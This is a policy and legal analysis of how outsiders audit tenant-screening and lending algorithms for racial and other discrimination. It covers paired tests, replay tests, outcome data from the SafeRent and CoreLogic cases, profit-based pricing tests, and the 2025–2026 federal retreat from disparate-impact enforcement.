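On advertising platforms, by contrast, a test needs information about the people who saw an advertisement. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of TikTok, reports that ad delivery systems remain largely closed to outside inspection, so outsiders still have to set up controlled accounts or buy advertisements.

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann suggested a middle course in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021), and later named it platform-supported auditing. The platform would give auditors extra functions or data while preserving their independence and users' privacy. For example, an auditor could submit two housing advertisements and an audience whose race she knew from voter records. The platform would report its software's estimate of each advertisement's relevance to Black and white users, without running an auction.

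To protect users, they recommend differential privacy, which adds random noise to published figures so that nobody can work out whether any particular person is in the data. A standard version adds noise to each count with a typical size of 1/ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. With ε at 0.1, adding or removing any one person changes the probability of any published result by at most about 11%, and each count is typically off by about ten people.

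If 5,000 people saw an advertisement, noise that changes a group's count by ten shifts its share of the audience by 0.2 percentage points. This hardly matters, because ordinary sampling error is already about 1.4 points either way. If only 50 people saw it, the same noise shifts the share by 20 points and makes the test useless. Protecting privacy also requires more noise if the auditor wants many figures about the same people. Privacy is therefore a good reason to refuse breakdowns only when the audience is very small.

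### Trade secrets and gaming

Screening companies and lenders also have sensitive files and formulas to protect. A replay test can run on the company's own computers, so applicants' files stay there and the auditor takes away only scores and counts. Casper and colleagues point to nuclear inspection, where the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors to work on site, and to financial auditing, where contracts bind auditors to secrecy and the law restricts conflicts of interest.

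The trade secret objection is weakest for the list of inputs. The OCC tells its examiners that the variables in a credit score are not proprietary, although their weights may be. An auditor can run a replay test without knowing the weights, but limiting the auditor to queries may not keep the weights secret. If a score is a simple weighted sum of 30 inputs, 31 well-chosen queries are enough to work out every weight. A duty of confidentiality protects such a formula better than limiting the auditor to queries.

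When the European Union was drafting its AI law in 2021, Google argued that there would always be better ways to check a system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated, and as a general rule it is. But Google had a point about matched comparisons, because running the model with one field changed usually reveals more about that field than reading the code. This supports letting auditors run the model rather than denying them access.

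Operators also worry that applicants will manipulate a score once they know what goes into it. But a confidential audit doesn't publish the inputs, and disclosure might encourage some behaviour that landlords want, such as paying rent on time.

The more serious risk is that the company will manipulate the audit. The auditor can make this harder by having the company deposit a copy of the model before she chooses the files, drawing the files at random from the stored applications, and not disclosing the changes she plans to make. If the company deposits a model cleaned up for the audit, she can detect this by rerunning the unchanged files and comparing the scores with the recorded ones, unless the substitute matches the original on every real file and behaves differently only on altered ones.

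A lender can avoid some of these difficulties by running the test itself, but outsiders may then never see the results. Under federal credit rules, the results of a voluntary self-test are privileged if the test creates new information that the lender could not have got from its loan files, and the OCC instructs its examiners not to ask for them. A replay test would arguably qualify, because it produces decisions on hypothetical applications. File review uses only existing records, so it would not qualify, and examiners may ask for the results.

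## Outcome data from lawsuits, monitors and lenders

Comparing groups of real applicants requires no matching. An auditor compares how many Black and white applicants a company accepted, or what each group paid, and asks what could justify the difference. The figures are hard to get because the company holds them and often doesn't know its applicants' race. Lawsuits, monitoring agreements and research partnerships have sometimes given outsiders access to these records.

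### Credit history and housing vouchers at SafeRent

Mary Louis and Monica Douglas, the two Black women in Massachusetts whom landlords refused because of low SafeRent scores, sued the company in May 2022. Douglas's landlord had relented by then. Both women had housing vouchers, under which a public agency pays part of the rent directly to the landlord, about 69% for Louis and about 57% for Douglas.

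The *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2023), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, sets out the plaintiffs' allegations. SafeRent gave each applicant a score between 200 and 800, based on credit history, bankruptcies, overdue debts and evictions, but not vouchers. Landlords chose a minimum score without knowing how SafeRent calculated it. When Louis appealed and offered references, her landlord, Metropolitan, replied that it could not override the result.

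The plaintiffs' complaint relied on national credit scores and contained no data on how SafeRent's applicants had fared. The national median was 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers, and the plaintiffs argued that a score built on credit history would reproduce this gap. SafeRent and Metropolitan objected that credit history was only one input to the score, and that national figures were not evidence about the people who had applied to these buildings. The judge let the housing discrimination claims proceed because the plaintiffs needed only a plausible inference at that stage.

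The objection still had some merit. Voucher holders all have low incomes, so the racial gap in credit scores may be narrower among them than in the whole population. SafeRent's scores for real applicants would have been better evidence, if combined with each applicant's race and voucher status and each landlord's minimum score. The case settled before the inference could be tested against such data at trial.

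A paired test could not have replaced them. Two voucher holders with identical credit histories, one Black and one white, would presumably have got the same score, since the plaintiffs did not allege that the formula used race. A replay test that added a voucher to a file would also have found no change, and the plaintiffs' complaint was that the voucher made no difference. On a $1,500 apartment, a tenant whose voucher pays 69% owes $465 a month, but SafeRent scored her as if she owed all of it. An auditor would normally count identical scores as a pass, which assumes that the two applicants should score the same.

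SafeRent agreed to pay $2.275 million, according to *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*, a case summary by Cohen Milstein, one of the plaintiffs' law firms. The court's *Final Approval Order* (2024) says the settlement is not an admission of liability. In a statement reported by Fortune (2024), SafeRent said it still believed its scores were lawful but that litigation was slow and expensive.

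The settlement also limits scoring for five years. Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024) quotes terms that restrict when SafeRent may give landlords a score or a score-based recommendation, and that require landlords to certify that any applicant they want scored does not have a voucher. Any replacement score needs outside validation, according to ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*. Cohen Milstein says the protection covers voucher holders in Massachusetts, whereas The Verge's *AI Landlord Screening Tool Will Stop Scoring Low-Income Tenants After Discrimination Suit* (2024) describes it as nationwide. Under either description, SafeRent can still use credit history to score renters without vouchers, so any racial gap among them remains.

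### Criminal records and the landlord's settings

The CrimSafe case in Connecticut involved the same company under its earlier name, CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions. According to the trial ruling, *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr et al v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC* (2023), a landlord using CrimSafe fills in a grid of 36 kinds of offence, entering how many years each should count against an applicant, up to 99 for a conviction and seven for a charge. CrimSafe then searches CoreLogic's database and reports only the records that fit those settings.

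Over one period, an unfiltered CoreLogic product found criminal records for 14% of applicants, while CrimSafe reported them for 6% of the same people. At WinnResidential, the landlord in the case, CrimSafe found disqualifying records for 762 applicants in 2018, or 2.2% of the total. These figures are not broken down by race. The *Page Proof Principal Brief of Plaintiffs-Appellants, Cross-Appellees* (National Housing Law Project, 2023) argues that screening on criminal history tends to harm Black and Latino renters because a disproportionate number of them have criminal records.

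WinnResidential's own figures, split by race, would have been far better evidence, although the size of any disparity would have appeared different depending on the measure. Suppose CrimSafe flagged 4% of Black applicants and 1.5% of white applicants. Black applicants would be nearly three times as likely to be flagged, but their pass rate would be 96%, compared with 98.5% for white applicants, a ratio of 0.97 that looks harmless. By the sample-size formula given earlier, about 1,270 applicants would be enough to detect this gap, and WinnResidential had roughly 35,000 that year.

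A paired test of CrimSafe would have shown no difference in treatment, because two testers with the same shoplifting charge would both have got the message "Record(s) Found". A test might have shown a difference at the next step, where WinnResidential's managers could look at the record and accept the applicant anyway, but organisers would have needed two people with matching criminal records.

Neither court had to decide whether CrimSafe flagged more Black or Hispanic applicants, because the trial judge found that the landlord, not CoreLogic, had denied the applicant the apartment. In February 2026 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld that result on slightly different grounds in *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols*. It held that the Fair Housing Act can apply to screening companies, but that a company is liable only if the refusal follows directly from its own conduct.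 In this case, the landlord's choices came between CoreLogic's conduct and the refusal.

The appeal court also held that the Connecticut Fair Housing Center had no standing to sue, since an organisation cannot create an injury by spending money to investigate a company. It reversed a $4,000 award to the rejected applicant over access to his file. WinnResidential had already paid $50,000 to settle a separate complaint.

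The ruling leaves a gap in accountability because the vendor and the landlord each put responsibility on the other. WinnResidential had told Connecticut's human rights commission that it did not know the facts behind the criminal findings and trusted its vendor's results, although the trial judge found that some of its executives could see the full records. SafeRent's score is harder to defend by pointing to the landlord, because landlords could not change how the company calculated it. The Massachusetts judge also noted that the Connecticut case had concerned a different product.

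### Estimating applicants' race

Outside mortgage lending, lenders rarely know their applicants' race. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) write that American law forbids lenders to collect it, while Black and colleagues say that lenders may collect it. Federal rules bar routine collection but make an exception for lenders testing themselves, which lenders seldom use.

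Lenders estimate race instead, usually by a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It starts from census figures on the race of people with a given surname, then adjusts for where the applicant lives. With only two groups, the calculation is

odds of being Black = odds from surname × (area's share of all Black residents / area's share of all white residents)

where each share is of the national total. Suppose a surname is equally common among Black and white people, so the odds are 1 to 1. If an area holds four times as large a share of the country's Black residents as of its white residents, the odds become 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. If the proportions are reversed, the probability is 20%. A Black applicant who moved from one area to the other would go from probably Black to probably white.

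Analysts often use these probabilities as weights, so an applicant with a probability of 80% counts as 0.8 of a Black applicant and 0.2 of a white one. This can hide most of a gap even when the probabilities are perfectly accurate. If a lender has 1,000 applicants with this surname in each area, and approves 40% of the Black applicants and 60% of the white ones in both, the true gap is 20 percentage points. But the weighted approval rates are 46.4% and 53.6%, a gap of only 7.2 points, because each group's average includes results for applicants from the other group.

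Now suppose the lender ignores race but approves 44% of applicants in the first area and 56% in the second. The weighted gap is again 7.2 points, but this time it is correct. The method therefore measures gaps caused by where applicants live well, but understates discrimination between neighbours. It can also overstate a gap if Black applicants are approved more often than white neighbours with the same surname.

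Coots and colleagues cite research suggesting that such estimates may substantially understate racial disparities in practice. Lenders use them anyway, partly because the federal consumer finance regulator described the method in a white paper and examiners accepted it. Data on disability are much harder to get. One engineer told Black and colleagues that lenders mostly tested for race and sex and, because regulators seemed satisfied with that, had little interest in working out how to test for anything else.

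### Comparing what each group's loans earned

An approval gap may reflect discrimination or a real difference in creditworthiness. The economist Gary Becker suggested looking at profits instead. Suppose a lender charges men and women 12% on one-year loans, then collects 96% of what the men owe and 98% of what the women owe. It earns 7.5% on the men and 9.8% on the women. It could have charged the women 9.7% and still earned 7.5%, so it overcharged them relative to their risk.

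Coots and colleagues applied this test to 79,251 three-year personal loans that a large American online platform made in 2019. Software made every approval and pricing decision. The researchers could see all the inputs to the platform's risk model, although the platform withheld the risk scores themselves. They added up each group's repayments and found the annual rate of return, r, that satisfies

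amount lent = Σ repaymentₜ / (1 + r)^t

where t is the time in years from the loan to each repayment. The platform had estimated borrowers' race from surnames and addresses, and the data included similar estimates of sex from first names.

| Borrowers | Annual return to the lender |
|---|---|
| Black | 7.7% |
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Men | 8.3% |
| Women | 9.1% |

On this evidence, the platform charged women too much for their risk compared with men, and gave Black borrowers relatively favourable prices. A difference of 0.8 percentage points comes to about $140 over a three-year, $10,000 loan.

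Default rates would have been a worse test than profits. A lender might approve everyone whose chance of default is below 10%. If most approved applicants in one group have a risk of about 2% and most in another about 8%, the groups' default rates will differ widely even though the lender applied the same rule to both. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality. Comparing profits largely avoids it if the lender adjusts each borrower's price to their risk.

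The comparison assumes that an unbiased lender would target the same expected return from every borrower, but this platform targeted higher returns on riskier loans. Its targets were among the highest for Black borrowers and men, so under fair pricing their loans should have been slightly more profitable than others. They were less profitable. The researchers also considered whether men and Black borrowers were better at rejecting expensive offers. The same gaps remained when they estimated returns as if all borrowers had accepted the first loan they requested.

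The most likely cause is that the model predicted risk inaccurately. Coots and colleagues trained their own model on the platform's inputs, leaving out race and sex. Their model underestimated default rates for Black borrowers and slightly overestimated them for women. The platform's interest rates fit this explanation. Among borrowers paying the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women defaulted less often than men.

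Adding race and sex to the rebuilt model corrected the errors. It would also have cut approvals of Black applicants by 3 percentage points and raised their average interest rate by 0.8 points, while approvals of women would have risen by 1.5 points. A lender could not lawfully make this change, because using race or sex to set a price is disparate treatment. Two ideas of fairness conflict here, correcting the errors and treating applicants with the same file alike, and a paired test can check only the second. A model that did not use sex would have given a man and a woman with the same file the same price.

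The profit test covers only people who received loans, so a lender could refuse Black applicants at random, price the remaining loans fairly and still pass. The test also depends on how borrowers repaid, and these borrowers were repaying during the pandemic, when job losses and government relief may have affected groups differently. No lender could have priced for that in 2019. The result is good evidence about one platform's pricing, but other lenders may err in other directions.

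### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Under the traditional test for disparate impact, even a justified rule can be unlawful if another rule would serve the same purpose with less harm. For a lender, this means looking for a less discriminatory alternative, a model that predicts repayment about as well but leaves a smaller gap between groups.

According to interviews by Black and colleagues, which mostly describe practice before the 2026 rule changes, lenders first rate each model's risk and give the closest review to those that approve or price loans. Testers then compare groups using either the ratio of their approval rates or the gap between their average scores, measured in standard deviations. Regulators never specified which measure to use or how large a disparity was too large, so practice varied widely. One interviewee's firm often skipped statistical tests when a model used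 ordinary credit data.

Another firm compared the default rates that a model predicted for each group with the group's past default rates, and considered the model low-risk if the predicted gap between groups was no larger than the past gap. This might catch the kind of error that Coots and colleagues found for women. But a model with a very large approval gap would pass if its predictions matched the past rates, even if another model could predict defaults as well with a smaller approval gap.

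The most common way to search for an alternative is to remove one input at a time and retrain the model. This works well for the invented postcode rule described earlier, where dropping the penalty raises the ratio of Black to white approval rates from 0.49 to 0.64. The lender then checks how much accuracy the model has lost. The method works badly when a model has hundreds of related inputs, because the remaining ones can contain much of the same information as the one removed. A few lenders instead train thousands of candidate models and pick the fairest of those whose performance is within 1% or 2% of the best.

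Lenders also worry that using race to improve a model is itself disparate treatment, so many withhold race data from the people who build models. One engineer described builders who learned that a model had failed but were not allowed to see the results, so they had to guess what to change. Another lender gave its builders a tool that estimated bias but limited how often they could run it, to keep them from inferring the race data through repeated runs.

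The most heated arguments are about accuracy. A standard measure, the AUC, is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. The model that Coots and colleagues rebuilt had an AUC of 0.665, with an error range of 0.662 to 0.669. Some lenders would reject an alternative that scored 0.664, which is within that range. Two people told Black and colleagues that firms tolerated larger drops in performance elsewhere, for example by waiting for a drop of 2.5% or 5% before retraining a model.

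Upstart's monitorship ended with a dispute of this kind unresolved. After the 2020 quote comparison, the company agreed with the group behind it and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, examine its model. The firm published four reports between 2021 and 2024. It found that Upstart approved Black applicants significantly less often than white applicants, and identified an alternative model that would narrow the gap. Upstart objected that the alternative was less accurate. Relman Colfax thought that a difference in accuracy within the model's margin of uncertainty should not rule an alternative out.

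The monitor's approach seems right as a starting point, since a lender can't know it is giving anything up if the loss is too small to measure. But two models tested on the same loans tend to make similar errors, so an analyst can often measure the difference in their accuracy more precisely than the accuracy of either one. The margin should therefore apply to the difference. A small but real loss may also cost a large lender a lot of money, and the law has no agreed figure for how much the lender must bear.

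Settling this required building another model and seeing how it would have performed, which takes applications and repayment records that a comparison of quotes doesn't provide.

Massachusetts challenged a similar input in its case against Earnest, a student lender, which settled for $2.5 million in July 2025. The state's attorney general alleged that Earnest's model for refinancing loans disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average default rate at the borrower's college. She also alleged that Earnest had not properly tested its models for disparate impact, and she objected to a rule that had automatically rejected applicants without at least a green card. A tester might find that rule by changing one answer on a form. To show that the college default rate harmed Black applicants as a group, the state needed to know who had applied and from which colleges.

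### When group results and paired tests disagree

SafeRent's score could give matched applicants identical results and still exclude far more Black renters than white ones. A system can also treat matched applicants differently without producing a gap in overall outcomes. In this invented example, a lender receives 100 applications from each group.

| Applicants | Strong files approved | Weak files approved | All approved |
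|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 50 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 50 of 100 |
| White | 40 of 40 | 10 of 60 | 50 of 100 |

The lender refused one in six Black applicants with strong files but no white applicants with strong files. It also approved some applicants with weak files, all of them white. A group comparison would miss both disparities because the overall approval rates are equal. A file review could detect them, as could a paired test that continued until the lender made a decision.

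The lender may have produced the equal approval rates by discriminating earlier. If its staff discouraged Black customers with weaker finances from applying, as testers found that bank staff did with some small-business owners, the Black customers who did apply would have stronger finances on average. Outcome data start with the application, so they omit the customers who were discouraged. A paired test of the first conversation could detect this discouragement even when approval rates are equal.

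Each comparison answers a different question.

| Comparison | Question it answers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pair | Does the company treat two similar people differently because of the trait? | A rule that excludes one group more often |
| Approval rates | Does one group get fewer approvals? | Unequal treatment that cancels out, and people who never applied |
| Profits | Does one group pay too much for its risk? | Unfair refusals |
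| Alternative models | Could the company meet its needs with a smaller gap? | What staff do with the model's result |

When a paired test finds no difference but outcomes differ widely between groups, the next step is to find the rule responsible and check whether it predicts what the company says it predicts. If matched applicants fare differently, the company can't defend itself by showing that the groups' overall rates are equal. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *Connecticut v. Teal*, a 1982 employment case. Connecticut had used a written test that disproportionately excluded Black candidates for promotion, then promoted enough of those who passed to balance the final figures. The Court held that this did not defeat the claims of the people who had failed the test, because the law protected each of them as an individual.

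## Using test results in enforcement

Paired testing became an enforcement tool in the United States because misled testers could sue, local groups knew how to run the tests, federal grants helped pay for them, and judges were used to the evidence. These supports developed for tests in which people visit leasing offices. Most are weaker for tests of software, and since 2024 some have weakened for leasing-office tests too.

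### A tester's right to sue

In March 1978, Sylvia Coleman, who was Black, and Kent Willis, who was white, asked Havens Realty about apartments near Richmond, Virginia, on three days. Both worked as testers for Housing Opportunities Made Equal (HOME), a local non-profit group. Each time, the company told Coleman that it had nothing available and told Willis that it had vacancies. That July, a Black man who was actually looking for an apartment got the same answer as Coleman.

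He went to trial and won, but the trial court dismissed the claims of HOME and its testers before hearing evidence, partly because it thought they had no standing, meaning no injury of their own to sue over. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court held that Coleman had standing. The Fair Housing Act forbids telling "any person", because of race, that an available home is unavailable. If Havens had lied to Coleman, it had injured her in exactly the way the Act was meant to prevent, even if she expected the lie and never wanted the apartment.

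The ruling has limits that matter for software. Willis had no claim as a tester because Havens had told him the truth. Coleman's claim as a tester failed because she sued more than 180 days after she last asked about an apartment, which was past the deadline at the time. The Court also contrasted the ban on false information with the ban on refusing to rent, which requires a "bona fide offer" from the customer, and someone who doesn't intend to rent can't easily make one.

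A tester's right to sue therefore extends about as far into a transaction as testers go. It fits a leasing chatbot that tells a Black tester nothing is available and offers a white tester a viewing, but it is poorly suited to a tenant-screening score. A low score is a judgement about the applicant, not a false statement that the apartment is taken. Someone who never receives an advertisement would also struggle to show that anyone had lied to her.

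No court seems to have decided whether an automated profile can support a claim. The Act protects persons, and an invented renter is not a person. The woman running the program could argue that the chatbot gave her false information when it replied to her message. But if she wrote under both names, she received the true answer as well as the false one, so it is hard to say how the chatbot misled her. The chatbot would also have reacted to an invented person's race rather than hers. A cautious organiser could use automated messages to find suspicious chatbots, then have a Black tester and a white tester write from their own accounts without seeing each other's replies. This is slower but much closer to the facts of *Havens*.

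Judges can follow a test like Coleman's without a statistician, because two people describe what the same company told them. Testing a chatbot has the added advantage of producing a transcript. A written refusal to accept housing vouchers needs little explanation, but a small statistical gap in offers of viewings would need an expert witness and careful records. The company might also have replaced the software before trial.

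### When an organisation sues

The Supreme Court let HOME sue for damages as well, if it could show that Havens had "perceptibly impaired" its counselling and referral services and drained its resources. Fair housing groups have since relied on this part of the decision, often citing the cost of the tests and the staff time diverted to a case.

That argument is now much weaker. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), medical associations sued the Food and Drug Administration for loosening its rules on the drug mifepristone. Citing *Havens*, they argued that the money they had spent opposing the agency was an injury. The Supreme Court rejected this, as a later appeals court opinion on FindLaw recounts. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas and Louisiana, has since held that an organisation cannot "spend its way into standing", according to 600 Camp's *Organizational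 Injury Standing*.

The Fifth Circuit had already taken a similar view of fair housing groups in 2023. A Louisiana group had sued the owner of Azalea Garden, an apartment complex, over an alleged near-total ban on applicants with criminal records. It listed testing costs, outreach and postponed projects as its injuries. According to Midpage, a legal research service, the court found that these were routine work, preparation for the lawsuit, or costs that had not been shown to impair the group's services. The group lost without a ruling on whether the ban unlawfully harmed Black renters.

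Other courts have asked for more evidence of the group's injury instead of ending the litigation, as in the Sixth Circuit's *Fair Hous. Ctr. of Metro. Detroit v. Am. House Grosse Pointe* and a similar case, both in 2025. In February 2026, however, the Second Circuit denied standing to the group in the CoreLogic screening case. In *US group-standing concept takes fresh blow in CoreLogic tenant algorithm appeal*, Whitford (2026) called the decision part of an increasingly narrow path for consumer groups in federal court.

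Individuals are in a better position to sue. A judge in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Tennessee rejected a landlord's argument that the 2024 limits should also apply to a man suing over his own treatment.

A group can probably still sue if a discriminatory chatbot makes its existing work harder, for example because counsellors must spend extra hours finding homes for clients whom the chatbot turned away, but probably not just because it spent $50,000 building a test. This limit is a particular problem for software audits, where building the test may be the main expense and there may be no individual tester to sue instead. State courts set their own rules on standing, so some groups may have a better chance of being allowed to sue there.

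### What remains of disparate impact

A model that receives no information about race will usually pass a paired test, so a lawsuit against it will often have to allege disparate impact. The Supreme Court allowed such claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project*. The Court relied on the Act's wording and purpose, its own earlier readings of similar statutes, and Congress's acceptance of the federal appeals courts' shared view that the Act allowed these claims.

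HUD's 2013 regulation sets out how the two sides prove a disparate-impact claim. On 14 January 2026, HUD (2026) proposed to delete it and leave the subject to the courts. On 10 August, HUD (2026) published a supplement to the proposal that would also remove disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive its money. Comments on the supplement closed on 9 October, and HUD does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December. Even a final rule would not abolish the claim, because an agency cannot overrule the Supreme Court's interpretation of a statute.

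One reason HUD gives is that President Trump ordered agencies in April 2025 to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible, on the ground that the law guarantees equal opportunity, not equal outcomes. HUD also notes that courts no longer defer to agencies' readings of statutes, so its regulation now carries less weight. Finally, it argues that companies trying to avoid liability will consider race and adjust their results accordingly, which is itself unlawful.

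HUD overstates its case when it says the old rules presumed discrimination whenever groups' outcomes differed. In the same notice, it acknowledges that a company could defend a practice by justifying it. The worry about race-conscious adjustment is more serious, and many lenders share it. But a company can drop an unnecessary input, or choose between two equally accurate models, without treating any applicant differently because of race.

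In its comment on the proposal, ACLU (2026) objects that HUD has no valid legal justification for deleting the whole regulation. It quotes HUD's secretary, Scott Turner, as wanting to send disparate-impact protections to "the ash heap of history". Some landlords' lawyers also object. The law firm Reno & Cavanaugh, whose comment appears on the website of an association of large public housing authorities, said it was deeply concerned.

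The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has already removed disparate impact from Regulation B, its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The regulation had recognised disparate impact since 1977, under the name "effects test", but an amendment effective from 21 July 2026 states that the Act does not provide for that test. A neutral input that acts as a proxy for a protected trait can still be unlawful, but only if the lender designed or applied it with the intention of helping or harming people because of that trait. A replay test could show that a lender's system penalises applicants from certain postcodes, but not whether the lender intended to discriminate.

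The CFPB mainly argues that the statute's text does not support disparate impact claims. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, replies in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) that the statute forbids discrimination "on the basis of" certain traits, wording that the Supreme Court has treated as compatible with such claims in employment law. It also cites Senate and House reports that, according to the old official commentary, show Congress wanted the disparate impact test to apply to credit.

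The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), another non-profit group and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, sued over the rule on 27 May 2026. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, so lenders must follow it for now. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that written arguments are due to continue until 12 January 2027, and expects the dispute to reach the Supreme Court, where it thinks the CFPB may well win. Disparate-impact claims look safer in housing. Spencer Fane, a law firm, points out that the CFPB contrasted the credit statute with the Fair Housing Act in a way that implied a stronger basis for disparate impact in housing, and HUD's opponents can cite that contrast against it.

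The table shows where each kind of claim stood in early December 2026.

| Decision | Disparate treatment | Disparate impact |
|---|---|---|
| Renting a home | Fair Housing Act | Fair Housing Act, through the courts |
| Mortgage | Fair Housing Act and credit statute | Fair Housing Act, through the courts |
| Personal loan or credit card | Credit statute | State law, or a federal court that rejects the CFPB's reading |

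### What federal agencies now want to see

HUD told staff to stop using disparate-impact theory in an internal memo of 16 September 2025, while its disparate-impact regulation was still in force. It told them to prioritise strong evidence of intentional discrimination instead. It also criticised earlier enforcement as "ideological" and said it had made housing more expensive and less fair, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor. The Real Deal's *HUD pulls back on redlining enforcement* (2025) reports that HUD used the memo to tell investigators to focus on banks' treatment of individual borrowers rather than their service to whole communities.

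HUD's priority is discrimination against a "bona fide purchaser or renter", and a tester is neither. The National Association of Realtors' *HUD withdraws fair housing guidance documents* takes this to suggest that staff should not pursue cases from testers or fair housing organisations. If that is right, HUD is turning testers away even though it has prioritised the kind of discrimination they are best at finding. Testers can still go to court, since a memo about priorities does not change *Havens*.

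HUD also withdrew its 2024 guidance on digital housing advertisements and a memo on testing for discrimination against voucher holders, according to WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments*. In complaints involving limited English proficiency, HUD's *LEP Enforcement Memo* now requires evidence that a company used language as a proxy for national origin. If an auditor changed only the language of the application form and the screening score fell, that result alone might not satisfy HUD.

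The new Regulation B also makes some paired tests of lenders less useful. The previous version forbade acts or practices that would discourage a reasonable person from applying because of a protected trait. The new version covers only statements, including images, that a lender knows or should know would make a reasonable person expect a refusal or worse terms. Encouraging one group no longer counts as discouraging another. The weaker encouragement that Black testers got when asking banks about small-business loans would be harder to challenge under the new wording, unless someone said something suggesting a refusal.

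Software also makes intent harder to prove. Suppose a model learned from past decisions to give lower scores to applicants with typically Black names. Nobody programmed it to do this, and the lender may not have known. A matched test is strong evidence of unequal treatment, but the lender's lawyers will surely argue that the lender did not intend to discriminate. That argument would be much weaker if the lender had kept using the model after an auditor sent it the results.

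Federal agencies are concentrating on intentional discrimination, so it is mostly up to private plaintiffs and the states to challenge a screening rule that ignores race but excludes far more Black renters. The Realtors expect state enforcement and private lawsuits to continue much as before, but that depends on whether anyone has the money to bring cases.

### Who pays for the tests

HUD's Fair Housing Initiatives Program is the main funder of private groups that enforce the Act. In early 2025 the government terminated some of the program's grants, and four groups sued. A judge temporarily blocked the terminations on 26 March, then lifted the order on 14 April after the Supreme Court ruled in a dispute over education grants (First Circuit, 2025).

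HUD later changed the terms on which groups could apply for 2025 money. On 26 August 2026, a federal judge in Massachusetts cancelled the new notices and told HUD to distribute the money under the previous year's structure, according to a press release from NFHA (2026), one of the plaintiffs. The judge called HUD's explanation that it was modernising and strengthening the programme "pretextual". NFHA counted the ruling as the third time a court had stopped the administration from attacking the programme. Still, groups will find it hard to keep trained testers if they can't tell whether next year's grant will arrive.

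NFHA's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* says that attempts to cut funding forced some groups to close temporarily and most to reduce services. It counts 20,805 complaints handled by private groups and the Justice Department in 2025, down 13% from 24,001 in 2024. These totals leave out complaints to HUD and to state and local agencies, because HUD refused to share its data with NFHA for the first time since the annual reports began in 1996. The Justice Department also refused, so NFHA collected its cases from the department's public website.

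NFHA argues that fewer complaints do not mean less discrimination. It is an interested party, but the argument is reasonable, since offices that close stop taking complaints. More than 55% of the 2025 complaints concerned disability, and many disabled renters know when a landlord has refused a request for a ramp or an assistance animal. Renters seldom notice discrimination by software, so complaints are a poorer guide to it.

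Accounts of HUD's enforcement work conflict. HUD says it is accelerating enforcement and has cut a backlog of cases by 27%, and it lists fifteen recent actions on issues such as sexual harassment, disability and families with children. GlobeSt's *HUD appointees accused of slowing investigations into housing discrimination* (2025) summarises a New York Times investigation, based on internal documents and six current and former employees, which alleged that political appointees had made cases harder to investigate. Both accounts could be true, and the 27% figure does not show whether enforcement has improved, because a backlog shrinks whether staff resolve complaints or close them without much investigation.

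Even with secure funding, local groups would need new skills to test software. Their testers know how to pose as renters and record what agents say. Testing a chatbot also requires repeating messages, noting software versions and separating real differences from random variation. NFHA has a Responsible AI Lab, but a small local group may have nobody who can do this work.

### Ways to compel access

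When an outside test cannot reach the decision, somebody has to make the company open its records. The main routes suit different cases.

| Route | Who can use it | What it can reach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court discovery | Someone whose lawsuit survives early dismissal | Records, decisions and possibly the model | Needs standing, and a settlement can end it |
| Bank supervision | Bank examiners | Loan files and models, without a complaint | Does not generally cover screening companies |
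| State investigation | State attorneys general | Company records, often before a lawsuit | Depends on the state's laws and staff |
| AI laws | Usually a regulator | Audits or assessments the law requires | The company often does the assessment |

Court discovery can reveal the most about a company's system, but it comes late in a case. HOME and its testers lost in the trial court before discovery had begun, and a group that lacks standing today would also lose before seeing the company's data. Having a rejected applicant as a plaintiff, as in the SafeRent case, therefore helps. Even then, a company may pay to settle before anyone examines its model.

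Bank examiners can review a lender without a plaintiff or a complaint. However, they check compliance with federal rules, and the rules under the credit statute no longer recognise disparate impact. Some lenders may stop searching for less discriminatory models if they think examiners won't ask about them.

State attorneys general now look like the most promising route for disparate-impact cases. Fourteen of them issued guidance on 17 September 2026 saying they would keep enforcing civil rights law in housing and lending, according to NFHA (2026). NCLC says every state except Mississippi has some law against credit discrimination, and that the laws in California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York are strong. Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its housing law in May 2026. Lenders that operate nationally can't ignore these states, and American Banker's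 *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* describes the result as a compliance minefield for banks.

AI-specific laws have so far relied more on paperwork than on matched tests. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to get an independent audit and publish selection rates by race and sex. These rates compare groups, not matched applicants, and the law does not cover housing or credit. Colorado's 2024 AI law covered both. As first passed, it required companies to assess high-risk systems for discrimination and let the attorney general demand the assessments, but it gave testing groups no right to sue or to query a model. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026.

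In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and criticised Colorado's by name. An executive order cannot override a state statute by itself, so the task force would have to persuade a judge that federal law or the Constitution overrides the state law.
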